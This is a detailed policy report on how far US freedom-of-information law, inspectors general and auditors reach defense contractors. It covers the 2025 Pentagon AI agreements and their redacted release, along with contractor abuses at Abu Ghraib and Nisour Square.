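FOIA reaches a contractor's documents only through the agency that hired the contractor. The Act binds federal agencies, so a company can ignore a request sent to it, and Congress has not passed the separate law for private providers that Volokh suggested. Even when a document in a company's files counts as an agency record, the agency can withhold it under one of the Act's nine exemptions. Outsourcing can therefore limit access to information when the firm keeps a document that an agency would have had to search for, or when it claims that a document the agency holds is commercially confidential.

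### Finding the contract and the agency

A requester has to describe the records well enough for agency staff to find them, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know a contract exists. Federal spending websites help with ordinary contracts. But the independent journalist Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* that "other transaction" agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the main public site. He also reports that in early 2026 the government began redirecting users of its older procurement database to a site that requires a login. Almost nobody had noticed a $3.5 million contract between OpenAI and US Cyber Command, although it was larger than the $2 million the Pentagon had committed under OpenAI's much better-known prototype agreement.

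The agency normally has 20 working days to decide on a request, and a requester who hears nothing by then can sue. The judge decides the matter afresh, and the agency has to justify whatever it withholds.

The Freedom of Information Act's definition of an agency includes executive departments, the armed services and government-controlled corporations. The last category could cover an AI company if the state took it over. Federal funding does not make a private organisation an agency. The Supreme Court has indicated that the government would have to supervise the organisation almost day to day, which it does with few contractors.

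A body led by outsiders can still be an agency if Congress sets it up as part of the government. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked for the commission's records and sued when it did not get them. The government argued that the commission was not an agency because it only gave advice. In *EPIC v. National Security Commission on AI* (2019), a federal judge in Washington disagreed because Congress had expressly established the commission in the executive branch. In 2020 he ruled that it also had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings.

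That decision depended on the wording of one statute, and the Pentagon can seek outside advice without Congress creating a body to provide it. In 2026 three watchdog groups sued under the advisory committee law, not FOIA, over Project Meridian, a panel on future warfare led by Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, whose companies hold large defense contracts. MITRE, a nonprofit contractor, coordinates the panel. According to Common Dreams' *Lawsuit Targets Secretive Musk-Led Pentagon Panel Over 'Enormous Potential Conflicts of Interest'*, the panel has met at least twice at the Pentagon, which has not released a list of attendees.

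### Which documents count as agency records

The leading case on documents in private hands is *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). Private doctors and scientists had used federal grants to study diabetes drugs, and other doctors who doubted their results wanted the raw data. The federal health department had the right to inspect the data and to take permanent custody of it, but had done neither. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records, because FOIA does not cover documents that an agency could obtain but has not. Justice Brennan, dissenting, would have asked how closely the information was tied to the agency's work and how much it would help the public understand that work.

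Freeman's model prison contract lets state officials see the operator's files whenever they like. Under *Forsham*, a similar clause in a federal contract would help officials supervise the firm but would not by itself make the firm's files available through FOIA requests.

The Court set out the current test for agency records in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), after a publisher asked the Justice Department for court rulings in tax cases. An agency must have created or obtained the document, and must control it when the request arrives. An agency controls a document that has come into its possession in the legitimate conduct of its official duties. The rulings qualified even though judges had written them. A contractor's report likewise becomes an agency record once the firm delivers it for official use.

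Lower courts have occasionally applied FOIA to documents that stayed with the contractor. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington did so for data tapes from a survey on smoking. A firm held the tapes, but it had gathered the data for the department, which closely supervised the work and controlled the results. Courts consider whether the document's creator meant to give up control, whether the agency can use or dispose of the document freely, whether officials have relied on it, and whether it is part of the agency's filing system.

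Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act in 2007 to cover records that a contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management". An agency can no longer put its files beyond the Act's reach by paying a company to store them. But the amendment covers only information that would be an agency record if the agency held it, and only where the contractor maintains it for the agency, so it does not cover everything a contractor writes while doing government work.

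Suppose a security company's guard shoots someone outside an embassy. The incident report the company sends to the State Department is an agency record. The guard's first account, the manager's notes and the emails about how to word the report are probably not, unless the contract gives the department control of them. If the guard worked for the department, the same papers would be agency records. The department might withhold some of them as internal deliberation or to protect the guard's privacy, but it would have to search for them first and might have to defend its decision in court.

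An agency can narrow the gap through its contracts and regulations. Under a Department of Energy regulation, if a contract makes the contractor's records government property, the department will release them on request even while the contractor still holds them. The usual exemptions apply, and the department is more cautious with commercially valuable data. The regulation matters most at contractor-run sites such as Los Alamos. It supports the view that better contracts can extend public access, but the department had to choose to adopt the regulation and write its contracts that way.

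### What the agency can withhold

FOIA's first exemption covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order to protect national defense or foreign policy. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 allows classification only if an authorized official can identify or describe the damage that release could be expected to cause. It forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Judges can examine the documents themselves but usually defer to a reasonably detailed statement from the agency. The exemption applies equally to work by soldiers, officials and contractors, so a refusal on this ground is weak evidence that outsourcing reduces access to records.

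The fourth exemption, for trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, depends on who did the work. It covers only information "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies but not federal agencies. For decades, if a firm had been required to supply the information, courts generally let an agency withhold it only if the agency showed that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

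The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. The majority held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Three justices would have continued to require genuine harm.

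A 2016 amendment to FOIA restores part of what requesters lost. An agency may now withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest protected by a FOIA exemption, or if another law forbids release. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that, under the fourth exemption, the agency must foresee harm to the firm's commercial or financial interests. Other courts may interpret the requirement differently.

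Under *Argus Leader*, whether the commercial exemption covers the results of an AI model test can depend on who runs the test. If Pentagon staff run it and write up the failures, the results are the government's own information and the exemption generally does not apply. If the developer runs the same test and submits a confidential report, the exemption may well apply. Either report could also be kept secret through classification.

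A further exemption covers information that another statute protects. For other transaction agreements, that statute is 10 U.S.C. 4021(i), under which disclosure of certain material through FOIA "is not required, and may not be compelled" for five years after the Pentagon receives it. The protection applies to proposals and their supporting documents, and to business plans and technical information that a firm submits in confidence. The firm must have submitted the material in a process, competitive or not, that could result in an award to the firm.

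The provision does not cover the signed agreement or the Pentagon's own assessment of the product. It also does not seem to cover reports that a firm delivers later as part of the work, although the commercial exemption may protect them. For the AI agreements signed in July 2025, protection of the original proposals should last until about the middle of 2030. Ordinary procurement is hardly more open in this respect, since a separate law protects proposals for competitive contracts indefinitely unless the contract incorporates them. Other transaction agreements probably reduce openness more because they do not appear on the public spending site than because their proposals are protected.

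### How firms block a release

Before releasing information that a company may regard as confidential, an agency must usually tell the company and consider its objections. President Reagan imposed this duty by executive order in 1987. If the agency still decides to release the information, the company can file a "reverse-FOIA" lawsuit to stop it.

A contractor cannot rely on FOIA alone to stop an agency from releasing its information. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the carmaker tried to stop the government from releasing reports about its workforce. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold information but do not require them to. But a firm can ask a judge to set aside the agency's decision as unlawful, typically by arguing that release would violate the Trade Secrets Act. That law makes it a crime for officials to disclose certain business information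 without legal authority. McDonnell Douglas largely won its 2004 case over aircraft servicing prices this way.

The judge in a reverse-FOIA case normally reviews only the reasons and evidence that were before the agency, so a company that wants to block a release has to make its case to officials first. Those officials have little to gain from arguing with the company, because releasing too much may bring a lawsuit from a supplier they need, while a requester who is wrongly denied records has to find the money to sue.

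### The lawsuit over the Pentagon's AI agreements

A 2026 case shows how these rules apply to frontier AI companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained by suing under FOIA, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages cover the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments.

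The agreements met the agency-record test because the Pentagon had signed them and kept them in its own files. The released text showed the public for the first time much of what the companies had promised to do. But the government heavily redacted many pages. It blacked out descriptions of products and services added after the original deals, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also removed an entire section headed "System Oversight" from an OpenAI amendment dated February 27, 2026.

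The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers it received on Google and xAI. The government had not yet released the two companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one. No news outlet appears to have reported a further release or a court ruling by early October 2026.

The release also started a dispute about what OpenAI had agreed to. Amendment P00003 called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom decline a military user's request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that The Intercept had asked only for final, signed agreements and had told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had accepted an expanded version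 of P00003.

When The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said the document was the signed version. A few hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. OpenAI said the Pentagon had proposed the clause in a draft, but that the company had rejected it and the signed agreement did not contain it. The Pentagon also said it had released a draft by mistake.

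OpenAI's own account establishes that the Pentagon asked for the clause. It is less clear whether the company ever accepted it. The lawyer's first answer and the absence of draft markings suggest that it did, but the lawyer withdrew that answer, and the document signed in February may refer to a later text of the same amendment. Both parties have seen the final agreement and deny that it contains the clause, but both also have reason to play the clause down. Biddle's employer, meanwhile, is suing OpenAI over copyright. The government could settle the matter by releasing the relevant passage of the signed amendment unredacted.

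If the Pentagon is right, the public learned of its request only because someone sent out the wrong file. If the case had been handled correctly, the requester would have received the final agreement, with no sign of what the Pentagon had first wanted. FOIA gives people access to documents but does not require anyone to answer questions about them. The lawyer gave the two answers during a lawsuit, and most requesters never reach that stage.

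Requests about the government's own use of AI have also ended up in court. In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for records of how the NSA used AI and how this affected Americans' rights (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, 2024). More than a year later, the legal news service Mealey's reported that in two cases over AI at the NSA and the Pentagon, the parties were still negotiating the requests or the agencies were still producing documents (*Parties*, 2025). The comparison gives little reason to think that contracting caused the delay in The Intercept's case, though it is imperfect because the NSA may itself use commercial products.

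Heavy redaction also extends to records involving smaller AI companies. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid more than $100,000 to one such company, which supplies generative AI to the military. When a reporter asked for records of a test, the Air Force released whole pages of redactions, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*.

The Intercept's case gives only limited support to critics of outsourcing, who predicted that requests would fail because firms hold the records or claim confidentiality. Here the government held the records, and confidentiality was one of two reasons for the redactions. No one can say how much more text the public would have seen without the companies' commercial claims unless someone counts the passages withheld on that ground alone.

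### Which AI records a request can reach

An AI system produces several kinds of record, including users' prompts, the model's outputs and logs of both. Where they are stored depends on how the Pentagon runs the system. Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data*, a guide for companies, notes that it may run in the agency's own environment, in a prime contractor's or on the AI provider's servers. The table applies the rules above to the main kinds of record. No court has yet ruled on most of these kinds.

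| Record | Likely position under FOIA |
|---|---|
| Signed agreements and amendments | Reachable, with redactions |
| The Pentagon's own tests and rules for users | Reachable unless classified or otherwise exempt |
| Prompts and outputs saved on a government network | Reachable in principle, but often classified |
| Test results and reports delivered by the firm | Contestable, mainly over commercial confidentiality |
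| Prompts, outputs and logs on the firm's servers | Contestable, depending on whether the firm keeps them for the agency |
| The model itself, installed on a government system | Contestable as a record, but very probably exempt |
| Proposals for other transaction agreements | Out of reach for five years, and often longer |
| The firm's internal emails and undelivered safety tests | Out of reach |

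Logs on a company's servers are the hardest to classify. If the contract requires the firm to keep them for the Pentagon and return them on demand, a requester can cite both the 2007 amendment and *Burka* to argue that they are agency records. If the firm collects them to improve its service and the Pentagon never looks at them, *Forsham* suggests that they are not. Where a prime contractor builds the model into its own product, the logs may be held by a company that has no direct agreement with the model's developer about public access. If nobody saves a log, a requester cannot obtain it, because FOIA does not require an agency to create one.

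The model itself is software, which may not count as a record. In *Gilmore v. Department of Energy* (1998), a federal judge in California refused a request for video-conferencing software developed at Sandia National Laboratories, which a contractor ran for the department. The judge found that the department did not control the software and that the software revealed nothing about how the department worked. A model that helps officials choose targets would reveal more, but its developer would have a strong claim that it was a trade secret.

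The Pentagon could bring many of the records whose status is open to dispute under freedom-of-information law by requiring firms to deliver test results and incident reports, and by stating that the firms hold usage logs on its behalf. The exemptions would still apply, but the government would have to search for the records and give a legal reason for each refusal.

### The British alternative

Under the United Kingdom's Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public authority counts as holding information if another person holds it "on behalf of the authority". This is broader than the American amendment because it is not limited to information held for records management, and it applies even if the authority never had a copy. If a firm guarding a military base keeps an incident log for the Ministry of Defence, a request to the ministry should cover the log.

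The UK's Freedom of Information Act does not cover information that a contractor holds for its own purposes, and contracts often fail to make clear which information that is. In a 2019 report to Parliament, *Outsourcing Oversight?*, the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, recommended a clearer legal definition of what contractors hold for public authorities. She also wanted the Act to apply directly to firms that perform important public functions. Ministers could already designate contractors in this way, but had used their designation powers for bodies such as Network Rail and the university admissions service, not for outsourcing companies. Scotland, which has its own Act, extended it to the operators of private prisons in 2016.

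British law also gives companies' commercial interests less protection. An authority can use the main commercial exemption only if it shows that release would harm someone's commercial interests, or would be likely to. Even then, it must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A separate exemption for information given in confidence can still protect some of what firms supply.

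A requester asking about an intelligence contractor has a legal route in the United States that is missing in Britain. Britain's Freedom of Information Act does not cover MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, the main intelligence agencies. Other departments can withhold anything that came from these agencies or relates to them, without showing that release would cause harm. In the United States, the CIA and the NSA must answer FOIA requests, though they often refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists.

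## Can inspectors general and auditors reach contractors?

Inspectors general and auditors can demand internal contractor documents that no FOIA request would reach, and with the right clearances they can read classified and commercially confidential material. Their legal powers over companies are strong but vary with the agency and the type of agreement. In Iraq and Afghanistan, a shortage of staff to use these powers limited oversight more than gaps in the law did.

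### What an inspector general can demand

An inspector general can subpoena documents relevant to an audit or investigation from any company, including a subcontractor that has no agreement with the government. If the company refuses, a Justice Department lawyer asks a federal court to order it to comply, and defying that order is contempt of court, which may be a crime, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Subpoena Program Frequently Asked Questions*. Courts have read the power broadly. In *United States v. Aero Mayflower Transit Co* (1986), companies argued that the Pentagon's inspector general was only collecting evidence for prosecutors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument and found the subpoenas well within the inspector general's powers.

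Most inspectors general cannot compel anyone to testify. The Congressional Research Service's *Testimonial Subpoena Authority and Inspectors General* lists only a few exceptions, including the inspectors general at the Pentagon and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The State Department's inspector general, who oversees the contractors guarding American diplomats, is not on the list. A private guard who saw a colleague shoot someone could therefore decline an interview, while a State Department employee who refused would risk her job. Contracting creates this gap, though a standard clause in larger FAR contracts narrows it by requiring firms to give investigators access to employees with relevant information. This requirement does not apply to small businesses or to purchases of commercial products and services.

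The Pentagon's inspector general has more power to compel testimony from contractors than from federal employees. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, he may subpoena testimony from people outside the federal government if he gives the Attorney General seven days' notice, but he must use other means to obtain testimony from federal employees. In 2025, his office investigated Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss military strikes in Yemen. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. The office could have subpoenaed a contractor who declined an interview.

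The defense secretary can stop the inspector general from opening or finishing an investigation that needs information about operational plans, intelligence or other sensitive matters, if he decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must tell several congressional committees about the intervention within 30 days, and the secretary then has another 30 days to send them his reasons. This power could hide a great deal, but it applies to work by soldiers and officials as well as contractors.

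### Contract auditors and the GAO

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) checks what firms charge the Pentagon, and its access to their records depends largely on how a contract sets the price. If the government has agreed to reimburse a firm's costs, auditors can examine the records behind them. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm receives an agreed sum whatever it spends, so auditors usually have no right to see its costs unless it had to submit cost data to justify the price. The DCAA can subpoena records, but its subpoena power is narrower than an inspector general's. In 1988, a federal appeals court held that the agency could not obtain Newport News Shipbuilding's internal audits.

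Tamimi, a company that ran dining halls in Iraq, used its fixed-price contract to resist auditors. It was a subcontractor of KBR, the Army's main logistics contractor. A Tamimi manager had paid kickbacks to KBR staff, and KBR later gave the company further subcontracts worth more than $700 million. The Defense Contract Audit Agency and the Commission on Wartime Contracting, which Congress had set up, both asked Tamimi for fuller records. Tamimi refused at a hearing in 2010, arguing that it worked for a fixed price, according to the commission's report, *Transforming Wartime Contracting* (2011).

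The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* lets the GAO sue an agency that withholds its own records. The GAO's access to a company's records depends mostly on the contract. Larger FAR contracts generally let the GAO examine records directly related to the work and interview the company's current employees, unless the agency awarded the contract through sealed bids.

Other transaction agreements for prototypes have a weaker rule under 10 U.S.C. 4022. As of March 2026, that section, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, required a GAO audit clause in any such agreement that provides for payments of more than $5 million. The clause covers all project participants, including subcontractors, but expires three years after the final payment.

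The exceptions favour companies that are new to government work. A firm is exempt if, in the previous year, it made no other agreement allowing a government audit. If its only government agreements in that year were other transactions or cooperative agreements, the GAO can see only the types of record that those agreements already opened to the government. The head of the contracting office can also waive the clause in the public interest, but must notify Congress and the GAO, with reasons, before signing the agreement.

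The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier AI companies have maximum values far above the $5 million threshold. But it had committed less than that under OpenAI's agreement, and the statute does not specify whether optional payments count toward the threshold. The inspector general's subpoena power does not depend on the amount, because it comes from statute rather than the agreement.

Auditors have published little about how the Pentagon buys AI. In 2023 the GAO reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for these purchases. As of early October 2026, neither the GAO nor the Pentagon's inspector general appears to have published an audit of the 2025 agreements.

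### The Iraq reconstruction inspector

The fullest test of these powers came in Iraq. In November 2003, about eight months after the invasion, Congress created the office that became the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR). Ordinary inspectors general each cover one agency, but SIGIR could follow reconstruction money across the Pentagon, the State Department and the US aid agency, USAID. By 2012, Congress had appropriated about $51.4 billion for Iraq's reconstruction.

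The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR) produced 220 audits and 170 inspections. *SIGIR Releases Its Final Report*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, also credits it with 90 convictions, 106 suspensions of contractors and 139 debarments. Courts had ordered more than $191 million in financial penalties by March 2013. SIGIR estimated that at least $8 billion had been lost to fraud, waste and abuse, so the penalties came to less than 3% of the losses. Not all of those convicted were contractors. John Cockerham, the defendant in one of the largest bribery cases of the war, was an Army major who awarded contracts in Kuwait.

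The office also started late. Reconstruction spending fell from $25 million a day in 2005 to $7 million a day by 2012, according to ABC News' *US May Have Wasted $8 Billion in Effort to Rebuild Iraq* (2013). SIGIR's *Iraq Reconstruction* (2012) says the office's investigations produced results only gradually because it was setting up a new organisation in a war zone. The work was also dangerous. A rocket attack on the US embassy compound in Baghdad in March 2008 killed one of the office's auditors, Paul Converse, according to SIGIR's *Final Report*.

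The State Department called the $8 billion estimate "premature" because inconsistent records made it impossible to measure the waste precisely. That is a fair objection, but in making it the department also conceded that the agencies had not kept the records an auditor would need.

The Commission on Wartime Contracting pointed out that logistics and translation, two of the largest areas of contracting, fell outside SIGIR's mandate. The commission wanted a permanent inspector general for overseas operations who could deploy at the start of the next war. Congress instead required the existing inspectors general at the Pentagon, the State Department and USAID to coordinate their work, and SIGIR closed in 2013.

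### How the commission reached $31 billion to $60 billion

Congress created the Commission on Wartime Contracting in 2008 to study reconstruction, logistics and security contracts in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its eight members came from both parties and could hold hearings and refer possible crimes to the Attorney General. In August 2011 it estimated that the government had lost between $31 billion and $60 billion to waste and fraud over ten years.

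The commission estimated losses as a share of total spending rather than adding up those that auditors had found. It expected the government to have spent $206 billion on contracts and grants in the two countries by the end of September 2011, and judged that waste had consumed 10 to 20% of this and fraud another 5 to 9%. The combined range is 15 to 29%, or about $31 billion to $60 billion. The members based the percentages on 25 hearings, 15 trips to the region and hundreds of audits, but they acknowledged that no commonly accepted method exists for measuring waste, so the range is best read as an informed judgement about scale.

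The headline figure is also a weaker measure of contractors' misconduct than it appears. Dov Zakheim, a member of the commission and former Pentagon comptroller, told PBS's *Report finds fraud waste by war contractors costs billions* that waste made up about $20 billion to $40 billion of the total, and defined it as money that the government need not have spent. Much of that waste came from officials' decisions. USAID expanded a farming programme in Afghanistan from $60 million to $360 million within weeks, under pressure to spend $1 million a day. The Army used a single supplier, KBR, for a decade of logistics work worth more than $36 billion. It later found that operating costs fell by 9% under a new contract that several firms could compete for. The commission applied that saving to the old contract and counted $3.3 billion as waste, an estimate that did not depend on whether KBR had billed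 honestly.

Stan Soloway, who led a trade association for government contractors, objected that the commission had focused on the number of contractors and neglected how to manage them. In Federal News Network's *What the wartime contracting commission got wrong* (2011), he argued that it should have separated the problems officials could control from those they could not. The controllable problems included the skills of purchasing staff and how long they stayed in the war zone. He had an interest in defending the industry, but the commission had also documented severe shortages of purchasing staff.

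### The shortage of people to check the work

Auditors usually arrive after the work is done. During the contract, the government relies on a contracting officer's representative to check on site that, for example, meals arrived, guards were at their posts and the building matches the plans. The representative reports failures to the contracting officer, who may be in another country. In a war zone, the representative is often a soldier who has another full-time job and little training in contracts, and who may go home before the contract ends. If nobody records a failure when it happens, an auditor may find only an invoice that appears to be in order.

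The commission found that the number of contract specialists across the government rose by only 3% between 1992 and 2009, even though contracting increased enormously. Overloaded officials often failed to enter firms' performance in the federal database, so another agency could hire a poor performer without knowing its history. Minow described similarly poor monitoring of Pentagon contracts.

The DCAA was short of staff too. Its backlog of unaudited contract costs grew from $406 billion to $558 billion in nine months, and it warned that the total would pass $1 trillion in 2016. The delays made it harder to find records and recover unjustified payments. Since these audits had historically recovered 0.2 to 0.4% of the money examined, the commission calculated that clearing the backlog would save $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. The DCAA later cleared most of it, partly by auditing only a sample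 of low-risk claims. This suggests that the government can fix this kind of weakness if it changes its methods and pays for staff.

Subcontractors were harder to supervise. The military's contracting database in Afghanistan tracked prime contracts but not subcontracts, even though Afghan subcontractors were paying insurgents for protection. On one USAID programme in Kunar province, these payments took up to 20% of the subcontracts' value. American courts often had no jurisdiction over foreign firms, so a subpoena might be impossible to enforce. The commission recommended requiring firms to accept the jurisdiction of American civil courts as a condition of winning a contract.

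### Whether later controls worked

Since 2009 the Pentagon has issued new rules for private security contractors and come to rely on independent bodies to certify the companies. It already had a system for tracking contractor staff. GAO's *Private Security Contractors* (2021) examined this oversight and found that the Pentagon could not comprehensively identify its security contracts or the people working under them. None of its three data sources, alone or combined, readily showed how many security contractors it had, what they did or which of them carried weapons. A search for "security guard" missed eight other job titles that might involve security work.

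About 12% of the deployed contractors listed as security guards worked for companies that were not on the Pentagon's list of certified firms. The department therefore could not show that its main safeguard covered them. They may still have been qualified, and some may have been doing work that did not require certification, because the Pentagon had never settled which jobs counted. A second GAO review in 2021 found that the tracking system could not sort contractors by the operation they supported, and that thousands of deployment records lacked status information.

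The GAO recommended that the Pentagon define security work, create a way to identify it in the data and put one senior official in charge of monitoring the system. The Pentagon agreed in substance. It named the official in October 2022 and expected to finish the new definition and data field by early 2025. In September 2025, the GAO's public tracker still listed both as planned, though the tracker may have been out of date.

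In Responsible Statecraft (2021), a commentator wrote that the Pentagon was better at tracking a missing rifle than armed contractors. The GAO was less harsh, crediting the department with progress that it might lose without continued attention. In early 2021, the Pentagon reported only about 1,500 security contractors in Afghanistan, down from a peak of about 16,400 armed ones in 2010. The tracking system has therefore not yet had to handle another rapid build-up.

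### Independence and an agency that acts

An inspector general can report that a firm overcharged the government, but someone else has to recover the money or exclude the firm from future work. In 2009 auditors reported that the State Department could seek $132 million from First Kuwaiti, the company that built the new US embassy in Baghdad, for deficiencies in its work. The department still had not recovered the money in June 2011, when a senior official promised the Commission on Wartime Contracting that it would try. In 2010 the engineering firm Louis Berger Group reached an agreement with prosecutors after allegations of massive fraud. USAID did not suspend the company, so it could keep competing for federal contracts. The commission recommended requiring officials to give written reasons when they reject a proposal to suspend a firm.

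Inspectors general also need protection from the leaders they investigate. A president can remove one, but since 2022 the law has required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch, without doing either. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the officials because the president could give proper notice and remove them again after 30 days.

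A few days after the ruling, while his own case was still open, Hegseth announced changes to the Pentagon's complaints system. He said he wanted to end anonymous, repeated and frivolous complaints, and he ordered faster decisions on whether a complaint was credible. Quicker decisions could help people facing baseless accusations, but investigations of contractors often begin with an insider who is afraid to be named. Federal law still restricts when an inspector general can reveal the identity of an employee who complains.

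The Pentagon inspector general's office has continued to investigate since the dismissals. In December 2025 it reported that Hegseth's use of Signal had violated department policy. The dismissals weaken oversight of both officials and contractors, so they do not by themselves make contractors less accountable than public staff. But an inspector general is one of the few outsiders who can examine a firm's classified work, so a contractor whose project matters to the agency's leaders benefits if the inspector general fears being fired.

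### Money and conduct

Judging by the record, inspectors may have ample power over contractors' money but weak power over their conduct. Auditors can examine many firms' bills in more detail than the Pentagon can account for its own money, because the department has failed every department-wide financial audit since the first in 2018.

But that evidence partly reflects what Congress asked for. It told SIGIR to follow reconstruction funds and asked the Commission on Wartime Contracting to measure waste, so both found more about money than about how guards treated civilians. The law lets the Pentagon's inspector general compel contractors to testify about deaths as well as invoices.

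The Pentagon's inspector general used such powers after Staff Sergeant Ryan Maseth was electrocuted in January 2008 while showering at a Baghdad base that KBR maintained. The inspector general concluded in 2009 that KBR had failed to ground electrical equipment or report the danger, and also found failures by military commanders and contracting officials. KBR denied responsibility. The Army later penalized the company under its contract by refusing to pay performance bonuses for early 2008.

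Maseth was an American soldier on an American base, and his family and members of Congress pressed for answers. Investigators could also still inspect the wiring. A shooting on a road in Baghdad leaves much less evidence, and the main witnesses may be the guards and Iraqis whom investigators cannot easily find. If nobody knows which contractors were armed or where they were, investigators may not learn that anything happened.

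Money can also be hard to trace. Tamimi withheld its records from auditors, and layers of subcontractors hid payments to insurgents. Inspectors have the most power over both money and conduct where the government deals directly with a firm and has someone on site to record what it does. After an investigation, however, misconduct by a contractor's employee is harder to remedy than overcharging. An inspector general who finds that a firm overcharged can identify a sum for the agency to recover. If he finds that a soldier broke military law, he must report it to the head of the soldier's service, whose commanders can discipline the soldier. A contractor's employee usually has no such superior in government, so the agency can penalise the firm but must leave punishment of the individual to the employer or a prosecutor.

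## Who answered for contractors' abuses in Iraq?

Contractors in Iraq faced their most serious accusations over Abu Ghraib prison in 2003 and Nisour Square in Baghdad in 2007. Courts-martial convicted soldiers over Abu Ghraib, but no prosecutor charged a contractor. American juries convicted four contract guards over Nisour Square, and a president later pardoned them. The outcomes differed partly because Congress changed the law between the two incidents.

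### Abu Ghraib

In January 2004 the Army asked Major General Antonio Taguba to investigate the abuse. The *Taguba Report* described a prison where nobody was clearly in charge. A military police brigade guarded the prisoners, and a military intelligence brigade wanted information from them. In November 2003 an order gave the intelligence commander control of the police units there, but both brigades carried on as before. Taguba wanted contractors kept out of more of the prison and put in recognisable uniforms, because they were hard to tell from detainees in civilian clothes.

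Taguba suspected that two Army officers, a CACI interrogator and an interpreter supplied through Titan were directly or indirectly responsible for the abuse. He recommended that the interrogator lose his security clearance and that CACI fire him and put a reprimand in his file. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report April 2026* (2026), this was because the interrogator had misled investigators and broken rules on abusive behaviour and on reporting abuse.

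In a second Army inquiry, Major General George Fay's team went further and urged the Army's top lawyer to consider referring three CACI employees to the Justice Department for prosecution, according to Government Executive's *Bad to Worse* (2004). The team alleged that the interrogators had abused detainees and sometimes refused orders from military personnel. CACI has always denied wrongdoing.

The information technology agreement that the Army used to get these interrogators did not cover their work. GAO's *Interagency Contracting* (2005) reports that the Interior Department issued CACI 11 orders worth more than $66 million in eight months, and that 10 of them fell outside the agreement. The agreement had no price for interrogators, so CACI billed for some of them as "Senior Functional Analysts" and for the staff who screened prisoners as "Training Specialists". The company told GAO that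 it chose job titles with rates that would cover salaries, overhead and profit. Most of the Army officials who were supposed to oversee the work did not know their basic duties.

Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers over the abuse at Abu Ghraib. Charles Graner received ten years in prison and Staff Sergeant Ivan Frederick eight. The U.S. Army's record of Frederick's case lists charges including conspiracy, assault and maltreatment. Both men implicated interrogators from the contractor CACI, according to a statement by former detainees' lawyers that Common Dreams (2015) published. But the Justice Department never charged anyone from CACI or Titan, another contractor, over the abuse.

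CACI kept its work in Iraq too. Interior's improper orders ended, but the Army replaced them with contracts it gave CACI without competition. The first lasted four months, and the Army then extended them to allow time for a competition. This fits the critics' prediction that firms keep winning work after serious failures, although the Army also urgently needed interrogators and could not quickly replace them.

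### Nisour Square

Blackwater guarded American diplomats in Baghdad under the State Department's worldwide contract for protective security. On September 16, 2007, guards in a Blackwater convoy stopped traffic at Nisour Square and fired on cars and pedestrians with machine guns and grenade launchers. Iraqi officials counted 17 dead, while American prosecutors attributed 14 deaths to the guards. About 20 other people were wounded. The guards said they thought that a car bomb was approaching and that insurgents were shooting at them.

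The State Department damaged the criminal case almost immediately. Its investigators took statements from the guards after promising not to use them in a prosecution, as public employers sometimes do when they question their own staff. The Justice Department charged five guards in December 2008, and a sixth pleaded guilty. A year later a federal judge dismissed the charges against the five because prosecutors had used the protected statements. An appeals court revived the case in 2011, and prosecutors dropped the charges against one of the five.

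In October 2014 a jury in Washington convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of voluntary manslaughter and other crimes. Slatten received a life sentence. The others each received 30 years, the minimum under a law against using machine guns in violent crimes.

In 2017 the appeals court ruled that 30 years was cruel and unusual punishment for these three men, whose government work in a war zone had required them to carry the guns. It also ordered a new trial for Slatten, because the judge should have tried him separately. A second jury could not agree, but a third convicted him of murder in 2018, and he again received a life sentence. In 2019 the judge resentenced the other three to about 12½ to 15 years. President Trump pardoned all four men on December 22, 2020.

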